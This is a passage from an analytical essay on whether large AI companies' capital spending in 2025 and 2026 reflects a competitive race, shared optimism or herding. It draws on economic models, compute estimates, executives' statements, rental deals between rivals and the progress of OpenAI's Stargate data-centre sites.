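3. Automation: the planner uses part of the compute to train models. Over most of the range, each tenfold increase in training compute lets AI do the same additional share of the economy's tasks. The rest of the compute runs "digital workers" that do those tasks.
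4. Output: digital workers, people, capital and natural resources together produce goods and services.
5. Reinvestment: the planner puts part of the larger output back into AI, and the cycle repeats.

Tasks that AI cannot yet do hold back the whole economy. The model represents this by combining the amounts of work done on all tasks, T_i, into a total labour input T:

T = (average of T_i^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.65 by default

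Because ρ is negative, doing much more of one task is a poor substitute for doing another. If AI did half of all tasks in unlimited quantities and people stayed in their present tasks, T would rise to at most 2.9 times its starting level. If all the displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks, T could reach 5.8 times its starting level. Output would rise by less than T until there was more capital to go with the extra labour.

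Even with this bottleneck, the model's planner would have invested about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. That is about 34 times what the four American companies expect to spend on everything in 2026. The planner invests this much before AI has earned anything because full automation is valuable enough to justify a great sacrifice to reach it sooner. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which announced the model, put the initial investment at nearly $20 trillion and advised against reading the results as precise predictions.

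The model's other results support that advice. With default settings, it predicts that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The same calculation produces the $25 trillion investment figure, so the implausible growth rate makes that figure less credible too.

### What doubt and uncaptured benefits change

GATE has optional add-ons that make the planner more cautious. One represents the benefits of research that spill over to other people. With the setting that Potlogea and Ho used, the planner chooses as though only a tenth of each dollar spent on research had any effect. This add-on hardly changed investment in 2025. Another has the planner assign a 50% chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30% of tasks. With both on, initial investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still around $16 trillion.

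The research add-on lowers the apparent return on research into chips and algorithms, but the planner still counts the full value of what the computers produce. It therefore does not show that the result survives when investors capture little of AI's value. In the expected-value example, the captured share applied to everything AI produced, and cutting it from 50% to 10% raised the necessary chance of success fivefold. GATE has no equivalent setting for the share that a data centre's owner captures.

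Potlogea and Ho are puzzled that actual investment is so far below the level that is optimal in the model. They suggest that investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes on AI profits, may worry about the cost of automating physical work, or may find it hard to imagine such a large change. They also write that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. They still take the results as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they would weigh this against the harm that AI development might do.

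Potlogea and Ho report criticism of the model from both sides. Sceptics object that it leaves out the slow spread of new technology through the economy, the robots that physical tasks would require, and market power, which could lead a company with few competitors to run fewer digital workers than a planner would. Some AI researchers think the model is too cautious because it does not allow AI to improve its own algorithms very rapidly without a matching expansion of the economy.

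The omission of market power matters most here. *GATE* lists among its limitations that it leaves out competing AI firms, strategic timing and prices. The model has only one decision-maker, so it cannot show whether companies are racing. Its $25 trillion figure is a version of the planner benchmark. If that figure were even roughly right, companies could be racing hard and still be spending far less than society should want.

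### From the whole economy to one firm

A company deciding what to spend has to consider how much its spending adds to its own profit, which can be quite different from what the economy gains. Suppose four firms each put up $750 billion of the $3 trillion in the earlier example. Together they have a 20% chance of success and would capture 25% of the value, sharing the profits equally. If one firm dropped out, the other three would still have an 18% chance.

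| Who counts the gain | Gain from the fourth firm's $750 billion |
| --- | --- |
| Society as a whole | $1.9 trillion |
| The fourth firm | $1.2 trillion |
| A single owner of all four firms | $480 billion |

The fourth firm's $750 billion of spending on data centres raises the industry's expected profit by only $480 billion, so a single owner of the industry would not pay for it. A planner would, because society gains $1.9 trillion. The firm itself would too, because it also takes about $720 billion of expected profit from its rivals. It is making a sensible bet on scaling, but 60% of its expected gain is business stealing. The firm's decision also depends on how much of the value the firms capture. If they captured only 10%, each firm's quarter would be worth $480 billion, and the fourth firm should not spend the $750 billion, even though society would still gain $1.9 trillion.

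Companies, unlike a planner, also risk bankruptcy. A planner can tolerate many years of losses as long as people have enough to eat, but a company that signs contracts for computing has to pay even if revenue arrives two years late. In an earlier podcast interview, Patel paraphrased Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that he would limit how much compute he bought because he did not want to go bankrupt if revenue grew more slowly than expected. Patel thought this caution had left Anthropic short of computing compared with OpenAI. A company may therefore spend less than the expected value of the bet would justify, and may lose ground to a rival willing to take the risk.

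### What companies would have to believe

In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) take companies' actual spending as given and work out what would make it reasonable. In their model, a firm's ideal stock of equipment rises in proportion to the firm's productivity. The five main hyperscalers spent $155 billion in 2022. If equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, that was enough to maintain a stock worth $620 billion. The five are on course to spend about $2.45 trillion from 2024 to 2027, if an estimate of $1.09 trillion for 2027 is right. After replacements, this would pay for a stock about 2.7 times as large. The spending therefore breaks even if productivity in the AI sector also rises to about 2.7 times its earlier level.

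That belief is bold, but far less extreme than the one in GATE. Wachter and Wachter calculate that a single jump of this size would add about 5 percentage points to cumulative economic growth by 2030. That is still roughly ten times what economists have estimated by adding up the tasks that AI can do.

The rise in productivity needed to explain the spending differs greatly between firms. If each company builds only for its own AI programme and takes no account of its rivals, Amazon's productivity has to double, Alphabet's has to rise to 3.1 times its earlier level and Oracle's to 6.1 times. General optimism about AI can explain Amazon's spending more easily than Oracle's. However, Oracle started from a much smaller base and may reasonably expect to gain market share.

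Wachter and Wachter assume that the marginal investment breaks even, so their method cannot rule out a race. They acknowledge that companies competing for a winner-take-all market may together spend more than any consistent forecast would justify. The figure of 2.7 is best read as the least that companies would have to believe if rivalry, herding and error played no part. The figure would be higher if much of the 2022 spending went to warehouses and offices, because spending on AI equipment would then have started from a smaller base.

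Optimism might also create the conditions that justify it. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero 2026) models a period of excessive optimism that raises the value of companies and pays for equipment cautious investors would not have funded. If the optimism lasts long enough, the economy reaches a point at which a large stock of capital makes sense even to investors who price it rationally; otherwise, the economy returns to where it started. On this account, a boom can begin with spending that current returns do not support and still lead to lasting investment, without any firm responding to a rival's plans.

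### Computing for other purposes

Much of the world's AI compute is used for purposes other than building ever more capable AI, although the discussion above treats the spending as a bet on it. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. Five leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta) together probably used less than half.

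The estimates measure compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running by then if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. OpenAI had disclosed 1.9 GW of data-centre power capacity. Epoch AI converted this to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, based on the power needs of the chips OpenAI was likely to be using. That is 11% of the 16 million or 14% of the 12 million.

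In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave a range for each developer, by which time xAI had become SpaceXAI:

| Developer | Compute at the end of 2025, central estimate (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
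| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The central estimates add up to about 6.1 million, or 38% of a world total of 16 million. If slower installation reduced the total to 12 million, the same estimates would make up 51% of it, but the figures for Google and Meta would also fall, so the actual share would be lower.

Some of these numbers are much better supported than others. Epoch AI checked the figure for OpenAI against the company's reported spending on cloud computing and got almost the same number, 1.64 million. The figure for Anthropic rests mainly on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). In the memo, OpenAI credited Anthropic with about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, although Anthropic had reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in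 the year or paid less for its chips.

Epoch AI says the figure for Google DeepMind involves "significant guesswork". Google said that about half of its computing for machine learning went to its cloud business. Epoch AI guessed that DeepMind's models accounted for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the half that Google used itself, or 46% overall, with a range of 32% to 67%. The rest of the computing served outside cloud customers and Google's other products, including advertising, translation and maps.

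Meta's other main use of compute is recommender systems, large AI models that predict which posts, videos and advertisements a person will respond to. Epoch AI guessed that these took about half of Meta's compute. Meta earns more than $200 billion a year from advertising, so a better recommender that raised this by 1% would bring in over $2 billion more a year. Meta said early in 2025 that most of its capex that year would go to its core business rather than generative AI, though it shifted sharply towards frontier models later in the year.

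Epoch AI did not break down the rest of the world's compute. Its users likely include smaller developers, companies that run freely downloadable models, and people who use AI to generate images or do biology research.

### Capex as a measure of a frontier race

Capital spending is therefore a poor measure of a race to build the most capable AI. Suppose that $100 billion of the four companies' $730 billion in capital spending has nothing to do with data centres, and that five frontier developers use half of the new compute in 2026. Only about $315 billion would then be for frontier AI.

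Even that figure would include more than the development of new models. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers and the rest for research and training. If all five developers divided their compute the same way, work on new models took about a fifth of the world's total. Individual training runs are smaller still. The largest cost about $500 million in computing, and the next generation may cost between $1 billion and $10 billion, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A $10 billion run would equal 1.4% of the four companies' capex for the year.

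Epoch AI found from records of chip purchases that the five main hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024. This increase does not mean that frontier labs are using a larger share, because owners may rent their chips to anyone.

Spending outside frontier AI can still involve rivalry. Cloud companies compete for customers, and Meta competes with other apps for people's attention. A company can also move chips between uses. Data centres built for recommendation systems may later train frontier models, and a company worried about a rival's models may value the data centres partly for that option.

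The frontier developers' share of the world's AI compute is also growing. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% to 20% of it at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if the two companies started with 20% and kept up that difference in growth, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. They could not grow faster than the world's total for much longer after that.

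Patel's figures for new capacity support the same conclusion. He estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic are taking about 30% of the computing added in 2026, measured by power, and expects them to take 40% to 50% in 2027. He thinks they could control most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028, but only if they can pay far more than today's prices to outbid everyone else. He also says that safety concerns have kept some of their best models off the market, which could limit the revenue they would need.

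So capex was weak evidence about frontier AI in 2025, but it should become stronger each year if these forecasts hold. This makes comparisons over time difficult, because spending on frontier AI may now be growing faster than total capex, while part of the earlier growth in capex had little to do with frontier AI.

### What ordinary motives predict

If companies are spending because they expect good returns, they should change their plans when news changes the returns they expect, such as news about customers' orders, the performance of larger models or the price of chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies may cut their investment sharply if it fails to produce revenue. Racing firms might be slower to cut because, as in the contested market described earlier, a firm that stopped alone would be worse off than if it kept spending.

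Under the two explanations, a company would also respond differently when a rival suffers a setback unrelated to demand, such as a refused planning permit. A company moved only by its own expected returns would carry on as planned or build more, while a company building early to be first could slow down and still be first. A slowdown would therefore be hard to explain by ordinary motives, but an increase would not rule out a race, since a contest for a prize can also lead a company to build more.

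A company with no interest in racing should demand the same return, after allowing for risk, from every use of its computers. Without a motive to race, Meta would give its frontier lab more chips only if it expected them to earn at least as much there as in its recommender systems. A company racing at the frontier would accept a lower direct return on those chips to keep up.

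## Which observations separate racing from shared optimism

Premise 2 of the argument from spending to racing is that rivalry explains the excess better than the alternatives do. The main alternatives are shared optimism and herding. An observation helps to choose among the three explanations only if it is more likely under one than another. Most of the observations people cite about AI spending are about equally likely under all three.

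### Changes in guidance during 2026

Several times a year, companies give investors guidance on how much they expect to spend. Fitzgerald lists the four companies' guidance for 2026 after three rounds of results. The last column compares the midpoints of the ranges.

| Company | January | July | October | Change, January to July |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $220 billion | +10% |
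| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion | +11% |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion | +10% |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $175 billion | $170 billion | up to +25% |

Amazon, Alphabet and Meta raised their plans by almost the same proportion in the same half-year, which may reflect higher memory prices rather than a response to one another. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in July that higher memory costs accounted for the company's extra $20 billion, Fortune (2026) reports. If memory made up a fifth of a company's budget and its price rose by half, the budget would rise by 10% even if the company ordered no extra servers. Alphabet and Meta may have had other reasons, but they buy in the same tight market for memory.

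A company with no reason to hurry might have put off some purchases until memory got cheaper. Amazon did not, but Jassy also said that even $220 billion would not give it enough capacity to meet demand, which is a reason to hurry with or without a rival.

In October the plans diverged slightly. Amazon and Alphabet left theirs unchanged, Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion, and Microsoft cut its forecast by the same amount. Changes this small are consistent with all three explanations. All three also predict that the companies will usually raise their budgets together, though herding perhaps predicts this slightly more strongly, since copying tends to produce similar numbers.

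### The reflection problem

In 1993 the economist Charles Manski named this difficulty the reflection problem. Someone who doesn't know how mirrors work and sees a person and their mirror image move together cannot tell whether the image causes the person's movements or follows them. When members of a group behave alike, economists have similar trouble telling whether they are responding to one another or to the same news.

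Suppose that each company spends b dollars more for every extra dollar that its rivals spend on average. Suppose also that a piece of good news about AI, which everyone reads, directly adds c to each company's spending. If every company ends up spending y more, then:

y = b × y + c, so y = c/(1 − b)

An outsider who sees each company add $20 billion after the news has one number and two unknowns, b and c. The increase is consistent with b = 0 and c = $20 billion, where no company is reacting to another. It is equally consistent with b = 0.5 and c = $10 billion, where half of the increase is a reaction to rivals. Observing more quarters does not help if all the news is shared, because each quarter gives only another value of y.

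A shock that hits one company alone, such as the refused planning permit mentioned earlier, would distinguish racing from shared optimism. Suppose the refusal directly cuts Amazon's spending by $10 billion. If b is 0, the other three companies don't change their spending. If b is 0.5, each of the three cuts its spending by about $2.9 billion, and Amazon's own cut grows to $11.4 billion because it responds to theirs.

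The real test would be harder to interpret, because the refused permit would also free up transformers, chips and builders for Amazon's rivals, which could raise their spending and hide a race. If they cut their spending anyway, that would count against herding on information as well as shared optimism, because a refused permit contains no news about demand for AI.

To run this test, an economist would need to know when each company ordered equipment and for which site. Annual capex is too coarse, because much of it pays for orders placed earlier. The bans on new AI data centres in Texas and New York might serve as the shock, if the companies had planned different shares of their capacity there. If companies with little planned in those states slowed down after their rivals lost sites, that would suggest racing. But projects driven out of Texas would compete for land and power elsewhere,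 which might slow everyone down even if they weren't racing.

The economic studies of AI spending described so far do not estimate b, so either value in the example could be close to the truth. Zhang and colleagues show that developers have a motive to react to one another, but not whether they do. In their estimates for each hyperscaler, Wachter and Wachter assume that it ignores its rivals.

### What executives say about the spending

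Without such an estimate, people often turn to what executives say. On Alphabet's earnings call in July 2024, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the risk of under-investing was "dramatically greater" than the risk of over-investing. He added that if Alphabet built too much, it could put the infrastructure to other uses. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, said on the podcast *Access* in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be "very unfortunate", but that he saw more risk in building too slowly and being out of position when superintelligence arrived.

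Both men were comparing the cost of building too much with the cost of building too little. A monopolist could make the same comparison. In the earlier example of a one-gigawatt campus, a 31% chance of high demand was enough to justify building even without a rival. Zuckerberg's remark is closer to racing, because being out of position matters much more if a rival is ready to take advantage.

Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly made a more extreme remark, that he would rather go bankrupt than lose the AI race. The investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast in 2024 that Page had said this inside Google. The remark deserves almost no weight because it is hearsay and Page has not run Alphabet since 2019, though he still holds a large share of its votes.

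Jassy's remarks in October 2026 are better documented. Fitzgerald quotes him calling AI "a once in a lifetime opportunity" and saying that it might be more convenient to spread the capex over 25 years, "but that's not the world that we live in". Jassy thus accepts that a slower pace would have advantages, and Cahn thought that a company with no rivals would choose one. But in this passage Jassy attributes the hurry to the opportunity and does not mention rivals. 鲍, in a Chinese account of the same call, also reports him saying that Amazon must invest to keep its leadership, which does imply rivals.

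The phrase about a lifetime dates back to at least October 2024, when Jassy called AI "a maybe once in a lifetime opportunity" and Amazon expected to spend $75 billion that year, Fortune (2024) reported. Because the phrase has accompanied budgets of both $75 billion and $220 billion, it cannot explain the difference between them.

Jassy has also given a reason that investors can check. In a statement Amazon published, he wrote that the company was not spending about $200 billion "on a hunch" and that customers had already committed to a substantial portion of the new cloud capacity. OpenAI alone had committed to more than $100 billion. By October, AWS reportedly had $578 billion in unfulfilled orders. An executive who exaggerates orders will have to explain the missing revenue later, so these figures are better evidence than talk of opportunity. They suggest that Amazon is building largely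 because it has customers.

But some of those customers may be racing. If OpenAI orders more compute because Anthropic has done so, Amazon can meet the order without caring which of them wins. The race between its customers would then raise Amazon's capex, even if Amazon would have spent just as much had Microsoft stopped building. The definition of racing applies to one firm at a time, so OpenAI would be racing and Amazon would not.

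Jassy also rejects the idea that one company's model will win the whole market. He expects six to eight models to be able to handle at least 95% of workloads within two to three years, according to *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026). People always assume that customers will use only the early leader, he said, "and it's never the case". If he believes this, Amazon has less reason to sacrifice profit to be first. But he would have reason to say it even if he didn't, because Amazon's Bedrock service gives customers access to many companies' models.

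### What executives gain by saying it

Investors were unhappy about the spending in October. Alphabet's shares fell 13% after it reported third-quarter results, according to *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising* (Subhani, 2026). Weaker growth than analysts expected probably contributed. Amazon's shares fell as much as 7% in after-hours trading, D'Innocenzio reports.

An executive whose company is racing has good reason to justify the spending by citing a huge opportunity rather than fear of a rival, because citing fear would come close to admitting that the returns may be poor. When Amazon first announced its plan to spend about $200 billion in 2026, it cited strong demand and opportunities in AI, chips, robotics and satellites, and said it expected a strong return. It would have had good reason to say this even if it was racing.

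Talk of spending at any cost can have a purpose too. A rival that believes Meta will accept enormous losses may see little point in competing. Such talk may also attract researchers who want plenty of compute. Zuckerberg may have meant what he said, but he would have had reason to say it even if he didn't.

Executives would very likely defend the spending whether the cause was racing, shared optimism or herding, so their defense of it does little to distinguish these explanations (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). Remarks that go against the speaker's interest are more informative, but they are rare.

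### Two lab leaders who would prefer a slower pace

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that and thought it would be better for the world. Fudenberg and Koh quote both answers in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and infer that each firm would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do the same.

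These answers are the best verbal evidence of racing, because shared optimism gives a company no reason to tie its pace to its rivals'. But Hassabis and Amodei said only that they would prefer a general pause to the present pace, not what they would do if their rivals paused and they were free to continue. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm facing a high risk of disaster stops if its rival stops, while a firm facing a low risk keeps going whatever its rival does.

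Amodei added that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" to slow down. That could suggest he expects some firms to keep going even if others stop. Firms that wanted to stop once the others had would need a way to check on one another but not much enforcement.

The two men were also talking about the pace of AI development rather than capital spending. Hassabis does not set Alphabet's budget. A company that slowed its research could still need more data centres to serve its customers.

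Supporting a pause on a condition that nobody expects to be met carries little risk and makes the speaker look responsible. Amodei took more of a risk in September 2026, when he publicly urged the industry to slow down. Semiconductor shares fell (Prior, 2026, *Wall Street Dismisses AI Slowdown Fears*). Anthropic nevertheless kept signing contracts for compute into October, by which time it had committed to spend between $542 billion and $567 billion on compute and infrastructure (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). This behavior is consistent both with wanting everyone to slow down but seeing no point in doing so alone, and with not meaning the call to slow down.

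### Rivals that rent compute to one another

How companies use their computers may reveal more than their leaders' statements. xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which is now part of SpaceX, built two large AI data centres in Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. In May 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. Epoch AI puts Colossus 1 at about 300,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half the compute xAI was using at the end of 2025.

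Selling computing power to Anthropic is surprising for a company in a race, since Anthropic had some of the best models on the market and was short of compute, but the terms make the deal less surprising. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in total, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), xAI was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2.

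Musk gave the same explanation, according to *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026). He wrote that he was content to lease out Colossus 1 because training had already moved to the newer site, Colossus 2. He also claimed a right to take the computers back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Epoch AI reports that the company planned to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than four times the size of Colossus 1.

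The price was also unusually high. In *Meta Compute*, SemiAnalysis analysts Eliahou Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart (2026) calculate that Anthropic pays SpaceX three times as much per megawatt as other cloud companies charge. They put the going rate for such deals at about $50 billion a year per gigawatt. In the earlier example, a campus whose equipment lasts five years had to earn $8.9 billion a year per gigawatt before operating costs.

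The rent and the notice period together put an upper limit on how much SpaceX values racing with these machines. Three months' rent is $3.75 billion. If SpaceX thought that using the computers itself for three months, and denying them to Anthropic, was worth more than that, it should give notice. The limit is high, and a company could be racing quite hard without reaching it. But a company that expected the winner to collect trillions of dollars, and thought these machines could decide who won, would be unlikely to rent them to a leading competitor.

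SpaceX has since rented out more compute. Forlini reports that SpaceX's deals with Anthropic between May and October give Anthropic access to up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. Google also rents from SpaceX, for $920 million a month until June 2029, or about $30 billion in total, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026). The article says payments start in October 2025, but only a start in October 2026 fits the total. SemiAnalysis puts the price per megawatt at four times the usual level. Google said the deal would help it meet customers' demand.

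Google also supplies Anthropic and Meta, both of which compete with its Gemini models. Meta agreed to pay Google more than $10 billion over six years for servers, storage and other cloud services, McLaughlin and Huang report in *Meta Signs $10 Billion-Plus Cloud Deal With Google*. A later agreement, worth several billion dollars, lets Meta rent Google's own AI chips to train and run its next language models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google and Meta reportedly strike new, multibillion-dollar AI chip deal* (2026). Both reports rest on unnamed sources.

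Amazon has a different reason to supply Anthropic, because it owns part of the company. It has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and may invest up to $15 billion more (Herrera, 2026, *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*). Anthropic has to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Amazon therefore gains as both supplier and shareholder when Anthropic does well, even if Amazon's own models lose customers.

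Anthropic is less comfortable with these arrangements. It warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" and could learn about its business from the capacity it orders, Forlini reports. Anthropic has started leasing data centres through other partners, under a programme called Anthropic Direct, and will pay $125.2 billion in rent over the five-year lease. This may be one of the clearer cases of a company committing money because of its rivals. Anthropic would have less reason to arrange its own data centres if its suppliers did not compete with it, though it also expects long-term savings. The effect on the industry's total spending may be small, because Anthropic would probably have rented much of this capacity from the cloud companies otherwise.

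Whether a racing company would sell computing capacity to rivals depends on what it is racing for. A company racing for cloud customers would sell to anyone, because it wins by renting out compute. A company racing for a lead of a few months in AI models might rent out its older computers at a high price if it could get them back quickly. Only a company in a winner-take-all race should refuse at almost any price. Sales are most likely under shared optimism, because a company that does not care about its rivals' progress has no reason to turn down the highest bidder. Herding has little effect on whether companies sell.

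The rental market also gives a company less reason to wait before building, since it can rent out any computers it doesn't need. SemiAnalysis thinks this is why Meta could contract for more than 5 GW of capacity in the first half of 2026. If its frontier lab fails, Meta can use the machines for advertising or rent them to others, and in July SemiAnalysis expected it to sign a rental deal soon. Meta may therefore be building early without much fear of its rivals, though SemiAnalysis also says Meta's lab needs to keep up with Anthropic and OpenAI.

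### Apple's and Microsoft's lower spending

Apple had the money to join the boom but mostly stayed out. It spent about $13 billion on capital spending in the year to September 2025, roughly a tenth of what Amazon spent in 2025. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next AI models would be based on Gemini.

Apple's restraint is some evidence against herding, because its managers could see what everyone else was spending and would have faced less criticism for a mistake their peers had also made. It is also slight evidence against the prisoner's dilemma, in which a company that holds back ends up worst off. Apple evidently thought it could hold back and license a model later, an option that Goswami's version of the game leaves out.

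Apple doesn't rent computing to other companies, so a data centre is worth less to it than to Amazon or Microsoft, whether those two are racing or merely optimistic. Apple also gets attention because it is an exception, and one exception is limited evidence about the companies that did build.

Microsoft lowered its forecast because outside suppliers delivered late. It would presumably have spent the money if it could, so the lower forecast isn't evidence of restraint. Nor can the delay reveal how the other three companies react to a shock to one company. They published their own guidance at about the same time, too early to have responded. The amount is also less than 1% of the four companies' combined forecast, and a response to so small a change would be impossible to distinguish from everything else that affects their budgets.

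### The response to DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed nearly as well as the best American reasoning models. DeepSeek had reported very low training costs for R1's base model. Investors worried that AI would need fewer chips than they had thought, and on 27 January Nvidia lost 17% of its market value, almost $600 billion.

The large American companies did not cut their plans. Within two weeks, Meta confirmed that it would spend $60–65 billion in 2025, and Microsoft kept to its plan of about $80 billion for its financial year. Alphabet announced $75 billion and went on to spend $91 billion. Amazon announced about $100 billion and went on to spend $128 billion.

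This could be the behaviour of companies that are afraid to stop, or of optimists who expect people to use much more AI as it gets cheaper. If the compute needed for each answer falls by 90% and people ask for 20 times as many answers, total demand for compute doubles. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made this argument at the time, citing the Jevons paradox, which is named after a 19th-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal.

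DeepSeek's release revealed a strong new competitor, which would make a racing company spend more, but it also changed beliefs about how much compute a good model needs, which could make any company spend more or less. A herding company would have kept its plans because the others kept theirs. Two weeks was also very little time to revise budgets that had taken months to prepare. Later increases reflect everything else that happened in 2025, including customers' orders.

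The companies' response would have been more useful as evidence if one had cut its budget and the others had then cut theirs without any further news about DeepSeek, because the later cuts would have been hard to explain by shared optimism.

### An illustrative calculation

The table below expresses these judgments as probabilities. "Racing" means that strategic racing accounts for at least a fifth of the companies' capex, and "shared optimism" means that capex would be about the same without rivals. Herding is a separate case. The percentages are illustrative, and another reader could reasonably choose different ones.

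| Observation | Probability under racing | Under shared optimism | Under herding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three companies raise their 2026 guidance by about 10% | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Executives defend the spending | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Two lab leaders would prefer a slower pace if others slowed | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| AI rivals rent compute to one another | 40% | 70% | 60% |
| Apple holds back | 40% | 50% | 30% |
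| Spending plans survive DeepSeek | 80% | 70% | 80% |

The table omits Microsoft's late deliveries because they are equally probable under all three explanations. Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives 4.8% for racing, 4.6% for shared optimism and 4.1% for herding. Someone who began by giving each explanation a one-in-three chance would end with 36% for racing, 34% for shared optimism and 30% for herding. Together, the six observations hardly change the starting chances, because the lab leaders' answers favour racing by about as much as the compute deals favour shared optimism.

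The result depends heavily on the probabilities assigned to those two observations. If there is only a 10% chance that a racing company would rent compute to its rivals, the probability of racing falls to 12%. If there is only a 10% chance that lab leaders who were not racing would say what Hassabis and Amodei said, the probability of racing rises to 65%. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the observations are independent under each explanation. They probably are not, since the compute shortage that pushed up memory prices also made the rental deals lucrative.

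One good test would provide more evidence than the whole table. Suppose a company loses a site to a planning dispute and a rival then postpones its own data centre. If that has a 30% chance under racing, 5% under shared optimism and 10% under herding, observing it would raise the probability of racing from 36% to 69%.

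## Stargate as a test

Outsiders can follow Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, from press release through contracts to working computers. A contract or a finished building is much better evidence of spending than an announcement, but it may not be better evidence of a race.

### The announcement of January 2025

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) introduced a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in American AI infrastructure for OpenAI, and to "begin deploying $100 billion immediately". SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, was responsible for financing and OpenAI for operations. The other initial shareholders were Oracle and MGX, an AI investment fund from Abu Dhabi, and the technology partners included Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip designer Arm. OpenAI wrote that the project would "secure American leadership in AI", and President Trump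 promoted it at the White House.

The partners did not say how much of the money they had, and they were still finalising their agreements. Verdict, citing a Financial Times source, reported that they planned to bring in more investors. By the end of 2025, two buildings in Abilene, Texas, were running, and Epoch AI estimates that they cost $7.8 billion. Spending on unfinished buildings would add to that, but the total was probably still far below $100 billion.

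Part of Stargate was also an existing project with a new name. Work at Abilene began in mid-2024, and five months before the announcement the developer, Crusoe, applied for a permit to build a gas power plant there. The new joint venture seems to have mattered less than its founders suggested. While Abilene was still under construction, heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* reported that the venture had signed no contracts, and that Oracle and OpenAI were building without SoftBank.

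### Who owns and builds the sites

At most Stargate sites, a developer constructs the buildings, Oracle rents them and fills them with chips it owns, and OpenAI rents computing capacity from Oracle. In New Mexico, for example, Stack Infrastructure and BorderPlex Digital Assets are developing the campus, and Oracle will lease it for 18 years. SoftBank participates mainly through its subsidiary SB Energy, which is building one campus in Milam County, Texas, and a much larger one in Pike County, Ohio.

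The figures below come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* and *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* and, for Ohio, from OpenAI (2026). They count IT power, the power that reaches the computers, and exclude cooling.

| Site | Developer | Operating in November 2026 | Planned | Estimated cost when complete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | 618–824 MW | 824 MW | $31 billion |
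| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | none | 1,400 MW | $53 billion |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Stack and BorderPlex | none | 1,750 MW | $66 billion |
| Pike County, Ohio | SB Energy | none | about 8,000 MW | not disclosed |

At most 7% of the planned capacity at these four sites is operating. The first three would cost about $150 billion together. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) listed seven American sites, including the first three in the table but not Pike County. At the same cost per gigawatt, all seven would cost about $260 billion, roughly half the sum announced in January 2025.

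### Progress and setbacks

Crusoe finished the first two of Abilene's eight buildings in about a year, faster than any other project that the research firm Cleanview has measured. The next two were due in March 2026, according to building permits, but Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reported in June that they were still not online. On 10 September, Oracle said it had delivered six buildings with 618 MW. Epoch AI estimates that the last two started operating around 1 November, based mainly on the seven months an earlier building took to go from a similar stage to completion. Oracle still described the campus as "nearly complete" on 20 November, so 618 MW is the safer figure.

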